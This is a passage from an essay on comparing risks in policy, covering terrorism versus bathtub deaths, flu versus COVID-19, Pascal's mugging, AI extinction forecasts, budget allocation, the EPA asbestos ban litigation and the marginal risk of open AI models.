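In 2017 Justin Fox, a columnist at Bloomberg View, made three objections to the bathtub comparison. First, terrorism, unlike a household accident, is an attack on civil order. Second, bathtubs are useful. Third, household accidents are many small, unrelated events with a stable yearly total, whereas terrorism includes a few huge attacks, so even fifty years of data may not be enough to predict the next year's total. Baruch Fischhoff, a past president of the Society for Risk Analysis, told Fox that people who look only at the average "are doing the analysis wrong".

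Anderson (2017), in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, adds that the comparison stops the analysis too early. If people judge security measures mainly by the fact that terrorism kills 1 American in 4 million each year, hardly any will seem worthwhile, and nobody will work out what each one costs and prevents.

How much large terrorist attacks matter depends partly on how likely they are. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) studied 13,274 deadly attacks around the world from 1968 to 2007. They removed the attacks of 11 September 2001 from the data, fitted several curves to the rest, and calculated an 11 to 35 per cent probability of at least one attack that large during the period. On these figures, 11 September was not especially unlikely, though Mueller and Stewart call it an aberration.

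The same work also partly supports Mueller and Stewart's argument. Under the power law that Clauset and Woodard fitted, an attack ten times as deadly is about one twenty-fifth as likely, so larger attacks add less and less to the expected toll. Cirillo and Taleb found the reverse for epidemics. Even with the 35 per cent figure and the curve extended to still larger attacks, attacks on the scale of 11 September or above account for around 100 expected deaths a year worldwide. Over 400 people a year drown in bathtubs in the United States alone. The bathtub comparison therefore still holds despite Fox's statistical objection, provided that only deaths matter and that future terrorists use the same kinds of weapon as past ones.

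Nuclear weapons would change that. Mueller and Stewart answer that experts have predicted nuclear terrorism before and been wrong. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 per cent a year. If that was right, eleven years without an explosion had only a 9 per cent chance of happening, so they are fair evidence against Garwin's figure. But if the true figure was 1 per cent a year, the chance was 90 per cent, and the record is almost no evidence against it. Their better argument is that terrorists would need to get hold of closely guarded material, set up a machine shop with skilled staff, and move a heavy, untested device into place without attracting attention.

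Mueller and Stewart also describe the bathtub comparison as "only a first cut", and they follow it with a cost-benefit analysis. They put the cost of the 2005 London bombings, which killed 52 people, at $5 billion, nearly all of it from indirect losses such as reduced tourism. The United States spends about $115 billion a year on domestic counterterrorism, so it would have to prevent 23 attacks of that size every year to break even. They doubt that it prevents nearly that many. Of 124 Islamist plots in the United States from the 2001 attacks to 2017, the authorities stopped 97, but most of the plotters were inept. They think that without those arrests the yearly death toll might have risen from 6 to 12, or perhaps 18.

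This defence is much better than the bathtub comparison because it counts fear and economic disruption and considers what the spending achieves. It still depends on the risk of rare, extremely costly attacks. Lowering the yearly probability of a $10 trillion attack by 1.15 percentage points would justify the whole $115 billion. Whether the measures do that depends on what terrorists are capable of, not on how many people drown in bathtubs.

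### Influenza and COVID-19

On 24 January 2020, William Schaffner, the professor who called the risk from the new coronavirus trivial, also told KFF Health News that it would be "a blip on the horizon" compared with influenza. Ten days later, Karlamangla (2020) made a similar comparison in the *Los Angeles Times* article *For Americans, flu remains a bigger threat than coronavirus*. Influenza had killed about 10,000 Americans since October, and the coronavirus had killed none. The epidemiologist Brandon Brown asked why Americans should fear something that had not killed anyone in their country, and said, "we need to shift our attention back to the flu". Another specialist thought that the likelihood of dying from flu, compared with the coronavirus, was "probably approaching infinity". The ratio was infinite only because the coronavirus had not yet killed any Americans, and a single flu death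 would have produced the same ratio.

Both articles also included reasons to worry. By 24 January each patient seemed to be infecting about two others, nobody had antibodies, and there was no vaccine or treatment. By the second article, the World Health Organization had declared a global emergency and China had quarantined more than 50 million people. The worldwide death toll had doubled three times, from 26 in the first article to 213 in the second.

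Influenza killed between 20,000 and 30,000 Americans that season. COVID-19 killed about 350,000 by the end of 2020 and more than a million by the middle of 2022.

Even before the outcome was known, the risk was not trivial. SARS, an earlier coronavirus, had spread to 26 countries and then disappeared after 774 deaths, none of them in the United States. Schaffner may have been right that something similar was the most likely outcome this time. But if there was a 5 per cent chance of a pandemic that would kill 500,000 Americans, the expected loss was 25,000 deaths, about the same as in the flu season that people were being told to worry about instead.

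This mistake is especially easy to make with epidemics because infections multiply. Taleb points out that an epidemic's growth rate varies within fairly narrow limits, but its death toll does not. If an outbreak starts with one patient and each patient infects two others, the tenth round of infection produces 1,024 new cases. If each infects three, it produces 59,049. The two outbreaks are hard to tell apart from an early death count.

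People choose COVID-19 as an example because it turned out badly. Mueller and Stewart object to this kind of selection in Taleb's earlier work, which they say dwells on the shocks that mattered and ignores those that came to nothing. The objection is fair, and one pandemic can't show that early alarms are usually right. But in January 2020 the comparison with flu would have looked just as convincing whether the new virus was about to disappear or kill millions.

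### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

If people multiply a harm's probability by its size, a large enough harm seems able to justify anything. Philosophers call one version of this problem Pascal's mugging. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith 2022) gives an example in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike that will kill billions if you refuse. You don't believe the threat, but you can't be certain it's false. A one in a billion chance of several billion deaths is an expected loss of several lives, which is worse than losing a wallet. If you assign the threat a lower probability, the stranger can always threaten a greater harm.

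An obvious answer is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, which is what risk managers mean by a de minimis risk. As Smith describes it, you drop every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and calculate the expected value as usual. This lets you ignore the mugger, but the result depends on how you divide up the outcomes. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a catastrophe that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year counts. But if you list a catastrophe in January, a catastrophe in February and so on as separate outcomes, each has a chance of about 1 in 12,000, and you would ignore all twelve. Similarly, in a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket's chance of winning falls below the threshold, so you would have to assume that no ticket wins. Smith proposes a measure of risk that isn't based on probability,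 and regards the case against ordinary expected value as far from decisive.

The case for regulating the imaginary Y doesn't depend on any of this. A disaster that kills 100 million of 8 billion people kills 1 person in 80, so if it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, each person's yearly risk of dying in it is about 1 in 80,000. Some regulators already treat any yearly risk above 1 in 100,000 as unacceptable, so a government can refuse the mugger and still regulate Y. The objection is much stronger against people who concede that a probability is negligible and then make up for it by counting all the generations who might otherwise have been born.

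Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman showed that the expected loss from warming could be infinite if the probability of warming fell slowly enough as its severity increased, and if the loss of welfare grew without limit as consumption approached zero. Society should then pay almost anything to reduce the risk. William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under such special assumptions, and that they have absurd consequences, such as that society should spend any sum to deflect an asteroid, however unlikely it was to hit.

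Nordhaus's reply shows that the expected loss need not be infinite, but the tail can still be heavy. If the worst possible loss is finite, as it is in Cirillo and Taleb's calculation, a heavy tail gives a large but finite expected loss that an analyst can compare with the cost of a rule. That expected loss may still be larger than the toll of any existing harm.

Most people may not want to weigh rare catastrophes by their size. In one experiment in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences, with an unlikely volcanic eruption as one example. The training did not change how much priority they gave to preventing human extinction. Perhaps it was too short, or perhaps they understood expected value but didn't accept it as a guide to priorities.

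### How reliable are probabilities of an AI catastrophe?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, question the probability assigned to a catastrophe rather than its size. They say a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is to derive the probability from a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency changes with size, but there is no such model for AI. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

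Estimates of the risk from AI vary. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with good forecasting records tried for months to persuade each other, but hardly anyone changed their mind. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecaster at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

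A good record on other questions doesn't show which forecaster is right about a rare catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. They also suspect that published estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high, since people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. And they argue that a government owes people a justification they could reasonably accept before it restricts what they may do, and that a guess doesn't provide one.

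Much of this is right, and nobody should treat 3 per cent as a measurement. But the risk could still be high even if the estimate is unreliable. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to know whether they would increase a risk that nobody can estimate. They want policies that do good on balance even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high.

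Experts disagree this widely in fields other than AI. *Gain-of-Function Research* describes two estimates of the chance that experiments on dangerous viruses will start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby used records of laboratory infections and put it at between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent a year for each laboratory. The virologist Ron Fouchier started from the same data, allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory, and arrived at one pandemic every 33 billion years. Even the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more than three million times higher than Fouchier's estimate. The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014 anyway. It had to make some decision about the risk, since letting the work continue would also have been one.

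Poor estimates like these can still be compared with the probability at which the conclusion would change. With 8 billion people alive, an existing harm that kills 40,000 people a year has a larger expected loss than extinction only if the yearly probability of extinction is below 1 in 200,000. The forecasters' median of 0.38 per cent by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, ten times that threshold. Hubinger's 10 per cent within a decade is roughly 1 per cent a year, two thousand times the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply to both estimates, but if they are right, nobody can be confident that the true probability is below the threshold either.

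They would probably answer that this is Pascal's wager again, because with 8 billion lives at stake almost any probability looks high enough to justify regulation. That objection has some merit. The calculation shows only that step 1 of the argument is unproven, not that any particular rule is worth having.

Another reader of the essay argued that, unlike with asteroids, it is unclear what the risk from AI would be if nobody did anything about it, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to make products people will buy. A forecast of extinction by 2100 therefore mixes the danger with guesses about how people will respond to it. A legislator needs to know how much a given rule would lower the probability, and could not learn that even from an accurate forecast of this kind.

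## The case for comparing measures instead of harms

The first two views rank harms, one by recorded loss and the other by expected loss. A third view is that governments should instead rank the measures they could take. The size of a harm then matters only as evidence of how much a measure would achieve.

This view starts from Hansson's objection to the sheer size fallacy, which is that a comparison can guide a decision only if it is between alternatives in that decision. In a passage that Curry reproduces, Hansson adds that people usually accept a risk only as part of a package, along with its benefits and whatever else bears on the choice. *Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues, had similarly argued that people accept options, not risks. For example, a commuter may drive to work because she prefers it to two hours on a bus, without having decided that the yearly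 chance of death is acceptable in itself. If a railway line opened, she might refuse the same risk the next day.

The point also applies to harms that a government tolerates. Road accidents kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, partly because people benefit so much from driving and partly because many of the remaining ways to make roads safer are expensive or unpopular. Neither is a reason to tolerate a new risk that has few benefits and costs little to reduce.

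### How to divide a fixed budget

Suppose a government has four teams of regulators and wants to minimize total deaths from X and Y. The first team on each problem takes the easiest measures, so each extra team achieves less than the one before.

| Deaths prevented by | First team | Second team | Third team | Fourth team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on X | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Work on Y | 30 | 15 | 6 | 3 |

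The best division is two teams on each, which prevents 105 deaths. Four teams on X would prevent only 75. Moving one team from Y to X would prevent 10 more deaths but allow 15 others, and moving one from X to Y would prevent 6 more but allow 20 others.

The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Let h_X(e) be the harm that remains from X when the government spends e on it, let h_Y be the same for Y, and let B be the whole budget. The total harm is

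h_X(e) + h_Y(B − e),

and if the government can divide the money finely, this is lowest where its slope is zero:

h_X′(e) = h_Y′(B − e).

Each side is a return on effort with the sign reversed, so the rule is to spend until the returns on the two problems are equal. If they differ, the government can reduce total harm by moving money from the problem with the lower return to the one with the higher.

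The size of X doesn't affect the best way to divide effort. The harm that remains from X is the harm it would cause if no one worked on it, minus the harm that the effort prevents. The first amount is constant, so it doesn't affect the slope. In the table, the best division is two teams on each problem whether X kills 400 people a year or 40,000.

The size of a harm can still affect the return, because many measures remove a percentage of the harm. If a year's work on road signs prevents 1 per cent of road deaths, it prevents ten times as many deaths in a country with ten times as many road deaths. So if X is ten times larger than Y and nobody has studied the available measures, it is reasonable to guess that X offers the better return. The guess becomes less reliable the more people have already done about X, which is why the spare team in the opening example did more good on the smaller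 problem.

The rule also assumes that returns diminish, but some measures achieve nothing until they are complete. Half a flood barrier stops no floods, so an official who looked only at the next month's work would never start building one. In such cases the government has to compare whole projects. In other cases the returns never become equal, because even the first team on Y would achieve less than the last team on X. Every team should then work on X. This is the only situation in which a fixed budget by itself supports doing nothing about Y.

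As long as the government counts both harms in deaths, it doesn't need to put a price on a life. This avoids one of Hansson's complaints about risk analysis, that general-purpose prices for lives make moral dilemmas look like arithmetic. Deciding how large the budget should be does require a price, but the exact figure may matter less than people expect. *Value of a Life* (Graham and Vaupel, 1981) compared 57 lifesaving programmes and found that, within a broad range, the value placed on a life usually made no difference to the policy conclusions. The programmes differed so much in cost that most were either clearly worthwhile or clearly not.

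### What uneven spending costs

If governments followed the budget rule, an extra dollar would save about as much life in one field as in another. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) used published analyses of 587 measures in the United States to calculate what each cost per year of life saved, and found enormous differences. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion for each year of life saved.

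Tengs and John Graham used 185 of these measures in a 1996 study of the effects of this unevenness. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) reports their calculation that spending the same money where it would save the most lives would save another 60,200 people a year. Alternatively, the country could save as many people as before for $31.1 billion less a year. Graham, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, called the lost lives "statistical murder".

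Heinzerling, a law professor, found a serious fault in this calculation. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental ones that would have been the responsibility of the EPA, which had put only 11 of them into effect and had rejected or never proposed most of the other 79. Yet Tengs told the Senate that the study had treated only 20 of the 185 measures as not implemented at all. The study therefore counted at least 59 environmental measures as at least partly in force, although no agency required them, and reallocated money that probably nobody was spending.

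Tengs replied that some implementation is possible without a rule. Heinzerling thought it very unlikely that companies would voluntarily pay for such expensive measures when most of the benefit would go to other people.

The same problem affects the most striking figures in the 1995 study. Nine of its ten most expensive measures were controls on toxic substances, and none of the nine took effect. The most expensive, at $99 billion per year of life saved, would have controlled chloroform from paper mills, and no agency had proposed it. Agencies often rejected such measures because of their cost, which suggests that officials were comparing costs and benefits better than the list implies.

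Heinzerling also objected that the studies leave out every benefit except lives saved. A rule that prevents a thousand cases of asthma and no deaths would count as worthless. Because the 1995 study counts years of life, it gives a measure less credit for saving an old person than a young one, a moral judgement that many people reject.

The figure of 60,200 is therefore unreliable, but the studies still support the weaker conclusion that cheap ways to save lives were going unused and would have been worth paying for wherever the money came from. More than half of the possible gain would have come from medicine, and only about 5 per cent from control of toxic substances. The studies don't show that environmental rules were the reason nobody paid for these measures. A factory's spending on filters isn't part of any health budget, and if the government dropped the filter rule, the owners would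 keep the money. Moving resources around within the EPA would have produced less than 2 per cent of the gain. The rest required moving money between organisations, and Tengs and Graham in effect assumed a displacement share of 1.

Average costs can also mislead, because the budget rule depends on what the next dollar would gain, and studies usually report the average gain from all the dollars spent so far. In a popular summary published by the NCPA, a think tank, Tengs reported that heart transplants cost $253 million a year and added 1,600 years of life, or $158,000 for each year. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $2.8 million a year, or $5.4 million for each year of life. On these averages, moving the $2.8 million from emission controls to transplants would add about 18 years of life and lose about half a year. But surgeons can't perform more transplants than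 there are donated hearts, so the extra money might add nothing.

### A test for a single rule

Legislatures rarely divide a whole budget at once. More often they vote on one rule, and they need to know whether it would do more good than harm. The following formula adds the rule's side effects and other costs to the inequality near the beginning. It restates ordinary cost-benefit reasoning and doesn't come from any particular author:

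net gain = b − d·a − s − c

- b is the harm that the rule on Y would prevent.
- a is the harm that the same effort would prevent if all of it went to X.
- d is the displacement share (written s in the earlier inequality).
- s is the harm that the rule itself would add to X.
- c is every other cost, including the burden on people who must obey the rule and whatever the rest of the effort would have achieved elsewhere.

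All the terms are expected values in the same unit over the same period. Suppose b is 20 deaths a year, a is 50 and c is zero.

| Displacement share (d) | Harm added to X (s) | Calculation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 20 − 5 − 0 | +15 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 20 − 20 − 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 − 50 − 0 | −30 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 20 − 5 − 25 | −10 |

In every row, the effort would do two and a half times as much good on X, so opponents are right to say it would be better spent there. The rule is still worth having if less than 40 per cent of the effort would otherwise have gone to X. In the last row, the rule diverts hardly any effort from X but fails because its side effects add 25 deaths to X. Opponents need evidence about how much effort the rule diverts from X if they rely on the first three rows, and evidence about its side effects if they rely on the last.

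For a new risk, b is usually the hardest term to estimate, but a legislator may not need an exact figure. With d at 0.1, a at 50 and no other costs, the rule is worthwhile if it prevents more than 5 expected deaths a year. If Y is a disaster that would kill 100,000 people, the rule has to lower its yearly probability by more than 1 in 20,000. Experts who disagree about whether the reduction would be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 can all support the rule, because either is enough. If some of them think it would be 1 in a million, the formula can't settle the disagreement, but they know they need to find out whether the reduction is more than 1 in 20,000.

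Side effects can also be good, as when incident reports help officials with older harms too, and s is then negative.

A positive result means only that the rule is better than no rule, and another version may be better still. Suppose a milder version of the rule in the last row would prevent 18 deaths instead of 20 and add only 5 deaths to X instead of 25. Its net gain would be 18 − 5 − 5, or +8. Someone who tested only the strict version would correctly reject it, but would be wrong to conclude that the government should do nothing.

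The formula has the usual limits of cost-benefit analysis. It adds up deaths regardless of who imposed the risk on whom, a distinction that matters a great deal to Hansson. Whenever c is above zero, it also needs a common unit for lives and money, which again raises the question of what price to put on a life. Some of these problems are less serious if people use the formula mainly to see which facts would change the decision, and don't treat the total as the final answer.

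### The asbestos ban

In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned nearly all products that contained asbestos. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers challenged the ban, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Asbestos was an old and well-documented danger, but the judges made three comparisons that people also make about new risks, and only two of them were useful.

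The court observed in a footnote that more than a dozen Americans would die from swallowing toothpicks over the next 13 years. This was more than twice as many deaths as the EPA expected to prevent with its quarter-billion-dollar bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings. The judges were illustrating the manufacturers' complaint that the EPA regularly rejected rules that would save more lives for less money. But the footnote doesn't describe any measure that would make toothpicks safer, or estimate its cost and how many people it would save. Without that, the comparison has no bearing on whether to ban asbestos pipe.

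The second comparison was between the cost of each ban and the number of lives it would save over 13 years.

| Asbestos product | Lives saved by a ban | Cost | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
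| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |

Brakes and similar products accounted for more than 100 of the discounted lives saved, at a comparatively low cost per life. This comparison bears on the decision because the EPA could have banned some products and not others. A ban that left out pipe, shingles and roof coatings would have saved about 5% fewer lives and cost roughly a third to a half less.

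The figures are rough, with errors that both overstate and understate the cost of saving a life. The EPA counted lives saved only up to 2000, although asbestos can take decades to cause disease. A worker who started at 20 would still be at risk more than thirty years after 2000. Counting later lives would probably have made the bans look cheaper. But the EPA also discounted each death from the date of exposure, as if the worker had died that day. At its rate of 3 per cent a year, a death thirty years later should have counted only about 40 per cent as much as an immediate one. The estimate for gaskets also relied heavily on data the EPA introduced after the public hearings. Without those data, the gasket ban would save fewer than 7 lives, at nearly five times the cost per life.

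The EPA argued that the lives the pipe ban would save after 2000, which it had not counted, justified the ban's cost. The court accepted that benefits nobody can quantify may tip a close case, but it did not accept that an agency can count benefits over a short period and then rely on the ones that fall outside it. That seems right, and it also applies to people who justify a rule on a new risk by appealing to benefits they have not tried to estimate.

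The third comparison was between asbestos and its substitutes. The judges thought the EPA had done its best work on brakes, and said they would have been tempted to uphold the brake ban if the manufacturers had disputed only its costs and benefits. But the EPA had not studied whether asbestos-free brakes would stop a car as well. Engineers it had commissioned to look into this could not say whether the substitutes were safe, and one of them testified that extra skidding accidents would outweigh any benefit to health.

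If the ban on brakes saved about 100 lives in 13 years, eight extra road deaths a year would cancel the benefit. More than 40,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads at the time, so this would have been an increase of about 0.02 per cent, too small to detect in the accident statistics. The size of the existing harm matters in a case like this, because a tiny percentage increase in a very large harm can outweigh everything a rule achieves. The engineers' evidence showed that the EPA needed to check for such an increase, but not that one would happen.

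The judges also distinguished between new and old cars. Manufacturers were already fitting nearly all new vehicles with disc brakes that contained no asbestos, so a ban for new cars looked reasonable. Older cars had brakes designed for asbestos, and nobody knew how well they would work with anything else.

The main concern with asbestos pipe was cancer. The likely substitutes were iron and PVC, a plastic made with a known carcinogen. The EPA admitted that making PVC pipe might carry as high a cancer risk for each worker as making asbestos pipe, and that making iron pipe might cause a similar number of cancers. If so, b and s would nearly cancel out, and the country would spend more than $128 million for almost no benefit.

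The court also cited an estimate that PVC plants caused up to 20 deaths a year. This figure was less useful because it covered all PVC production. The ban would have caused only the deaths from making additional pipe, and stricter controls on the plants might have reduced the 20 deaths to one. By weighing the deaths from all PVC production against the few lives that the pipe ban would save, the judges came close to repeating the toothpick comparison.

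The EPA argued that action against a serious, well-known danger should not wait until somebody had measured the risk of every replacement. The court agreed that the agency need not look for every possible problem, but held that it must respond when someone presents credible evidence that a substitute is dangerous. This is a sensible compromise, since analysis also takes effort. The judges were more demanding about alternatives to a ban. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the "least burdensome" adequate measure, and the EPA had compared a total ban only with no further regulation. The court said the agency should have started with the mildest options, such as warning labels, and worked out the costs and benefits of each. Comparing measures this thoroughly can delay a good rule for years, leaving the people it would have protected at risk.

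Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported. The ban covered replacement brakes, which had caused much difficulty in 1991, though by 2024 there were probably few cars left with brakes designed for asbestos.

This ban involved a trade-off too. ASDWA's *EPA Finalizes Asbestos Ban* (2024), a notice from an association of state drinking-water officials, explains that eight plants still used asbestos to make chlorine and another chemical for disinfecting water. A sudden ban might have reduced the supply of these chemicals. The EPA immediately stopped imports of asbestos for these plants but gave them time to change their equipment. Giving them time lowers s but also lowers b somewhat.

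The EPA began to reconsider the ban in 2025 but gave up that July, according to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026). Chemical companies' associations told the same appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, that the ban went too far, while a trade union and public health groups said it did not go far enough. The court dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* on 19 November 2026 because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured them or their members. The ban therefore stands, but the court did not consider whether the EPA had compared costs, benefits and substitutes properly this time.

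Other judges on the court had recently shown that they still examine such work closely. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that in September they struck down a 2024 EPA rule on methylene chloride because they found the agency's risk assessment lacked substantial evidence.

### One step at a time

Asbestos was unusual because the statute required the EPA to compare alternatives. American lawmakers are mostly free to regulate a smaller harm and leave a larger one alone. The classic case is *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), about an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription but exempted shops that sold ready-made glasses. The opticians said this was unequal treatment. The Supreme Court upheld the law because "reform may take one step at a time", starting with whatever part of a problem seems most acute to the legislature.

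The Court applied the idea to a global problem in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The EPA had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. It argued that Massachusetts could not sue because a rule would make no real difference when emissions from countries such as China and India were growing so fast. The Court replied that agencies do not generally solve massive problems "in one fell regulatory swoop". American vehicles produced about 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and cutting those would slow the growth in global emissions whatever other countries did. In the formula, b is the difference between the world with the rule and the world without it, and a large harm from other sources doesn't make that difference zero.

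These decisions concern what lawmakers are allowed to do. A legislature can act within its powers and still waste its time, so the doctrine does not refute evidence that the same effort would do much more good elsewhere and would actually be redirected there.

Courts are less forgiving when a law restricts speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. The state's expert had said the games affected children about as much as violence on television did, and had found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons. Because California had not restricted the cartoons, the Court questioned whether the state was trying to protect children or simply disliked video games.

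Here the neglected harm is evidence about the government's motive. That evidence is strongest when, as in *Brown*, the neglected harm is of the same kind and the government could have dealt with it in the same way. A state's neglect of road safety is weak evidence about why it restricts video games. Even in speech cases, lawmakers don't have to deal with everything at once. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Court upheld Florida's ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money, even though the state let their campaign committees ask for it.

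## How much risk the new thing adds

The first term in the net-gain test is the harm a rule would prevent. For a new technology, this can't exceed the marginal risk, which is the risk the technology adds to the baseline. In the opening example of the industrial accident, the absolute risk was 50 expected deaths a year, of which 30 were marginal.

### The same harm by another route

People who oppose rules on AI often say that a criminal could find the same information with a search engine. This is a much better kind of argument than the comparison with influenza, although both point to something that already exists. A search engine is another route to the same harm, so its availability affects how much harm a restriction on AI would prevent. Likewise, the case for restricting AI that writes fraudulent emails depends partly on whether criminals already write them by hand, but not on whether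 burglars steal more than email fraudsters do.

The argument holds only if people would actually take the other route. Suppose 100 people a year would use a chatbot to attempt some crime. If the chatbot refused, 60 would use older methods and 40 would give up because the work was too hard. The restriction would prevent 40 attempts, even though all 100 people could have used the older methods. So it isn't enough to show that people could do it anyway, because the added risk also depends on how much time, money and skill the new method saves.

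A low marginal risk is also not a reason to put up with the existing harm. If AI adds little to email fraud, a rule on AI will do little to reduce it, but better spam filters may still help a lot.

### Six steps applied to phishing

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most influential method for estimating marginal risk from AI. An open model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know how much risk open models add beyond that from closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and from older technology such as web search.

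"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out six steps for assessing added risk and uses them to assess seven earlier studies. One is Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent email written for a particular person.

| Step | Question about phishing | What Hazell's study contained |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would send the emails, and how? | A clear answer: low-skilled criminals who plan the fraud and leave the writing to a model |
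| 2. Existing risk | How much damage does phishing do without open models? | Examples of successful frauds, but no estimate of the total damage |
| 3. Existing defences | How much do email services and operating systems already block? | A brief discussion, with little on how well the defences work |
| 4. Marginal risk | Do open models help criminals get past those defences? | No analysis |
| 5. Ease of defence | Could new defences cancel the increase? | Some discussion of AI-based defences, but not of whether anyone needs them |
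| 6. Uncertainty | What does the conclusion assume? | No explicit analysis of assumptions, such as that existing defences will fail |

Some invented figures show why the missing steps matter. Criminals send 10 million phishing emails a year, filters stop 98 per cent, and 1 per cent of the people who receive the rest lose money, which makes 2,000 victims. An AI model then makes the emails more convincing, so that 1.5 per cent of recipients lose money and the number of victims rises to 3,000. The model adds 1,000 victims, but an analyst who checked only whether it can write a convincing email might blame it for all 3,000. If email companies respond with filters that stop 98.5 per cent, the number of victims falls to 2,250, which is 250 more than before the model.

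The added risk also depends on the baseline used for comparison. If closed chatbots write equally good phishing emails and seldom refuse, publishing the weights of a similar model adds very little phishing risk. Kapoor and colleagues accept several baselines, but warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because people can often bypass their safeguards.

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, these six aren't necessarily wrong, but they don't show by themselves that open models increase the risk. They don't show that the risk is low either. In a summary for Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, Kapoor and colleagues call an MIT study a "cautionary tale" about leaving out the comparison with closed models and web search.

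The method doesn't always favour people who oppose restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to two kinds of misuse. For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use AI too. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable. People have used Photoshop for this for years, but open models let someone with no skill make images of a chosen person, sometimes on a phone. Older tools existed in both cases, so their existence alone didn't determine how large the marginal risk was.

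Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of open models and can't account for unforeseen dangers. They also left out scenarios in which AI takes over. In judging the risk from security flaws, they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, could find unknown security flaws and use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, largely on its own, if it had the right tools and access. Defenders can use such models too, so this doesn't prove that attackers now have the advantage, but the 2024 analysis needs to be redone before anyone relies on its judgement about security flaws.

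### How two government reports used the idea

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, built its 2024 report on open models around marginal risk. It recommended monitoring these models but not restricting them, as NTIA (2024) explained in a fact sheet. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Open models pose more of it than closed models do.
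- Large general-purpose models pose more of it than smaller models or other technology, such as search engines.
- Future open models would add to what the published ones already make possible.

The third condition makes sense for a ban on publishing weights, since a ban can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. But it is hard to meet in time. NTIA acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release, when a restriction would be too late. NTIA also cautioned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to release an unsafe open model.

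Governor Newsom asked for advice after he vetoed SB 1047. In response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, which it described as risk beyond what society is "accustomed to" from earlier technologies. This wording is a little loose, because people can be accustomed to a risk that is far too high.

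Their conclusion differed from NTIA's. Because the evidence about several serious risks was inconclusive, they favoured policies that would produce more of it, such as company disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting. They also didn't want policymakers to wait for observed harm, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode.

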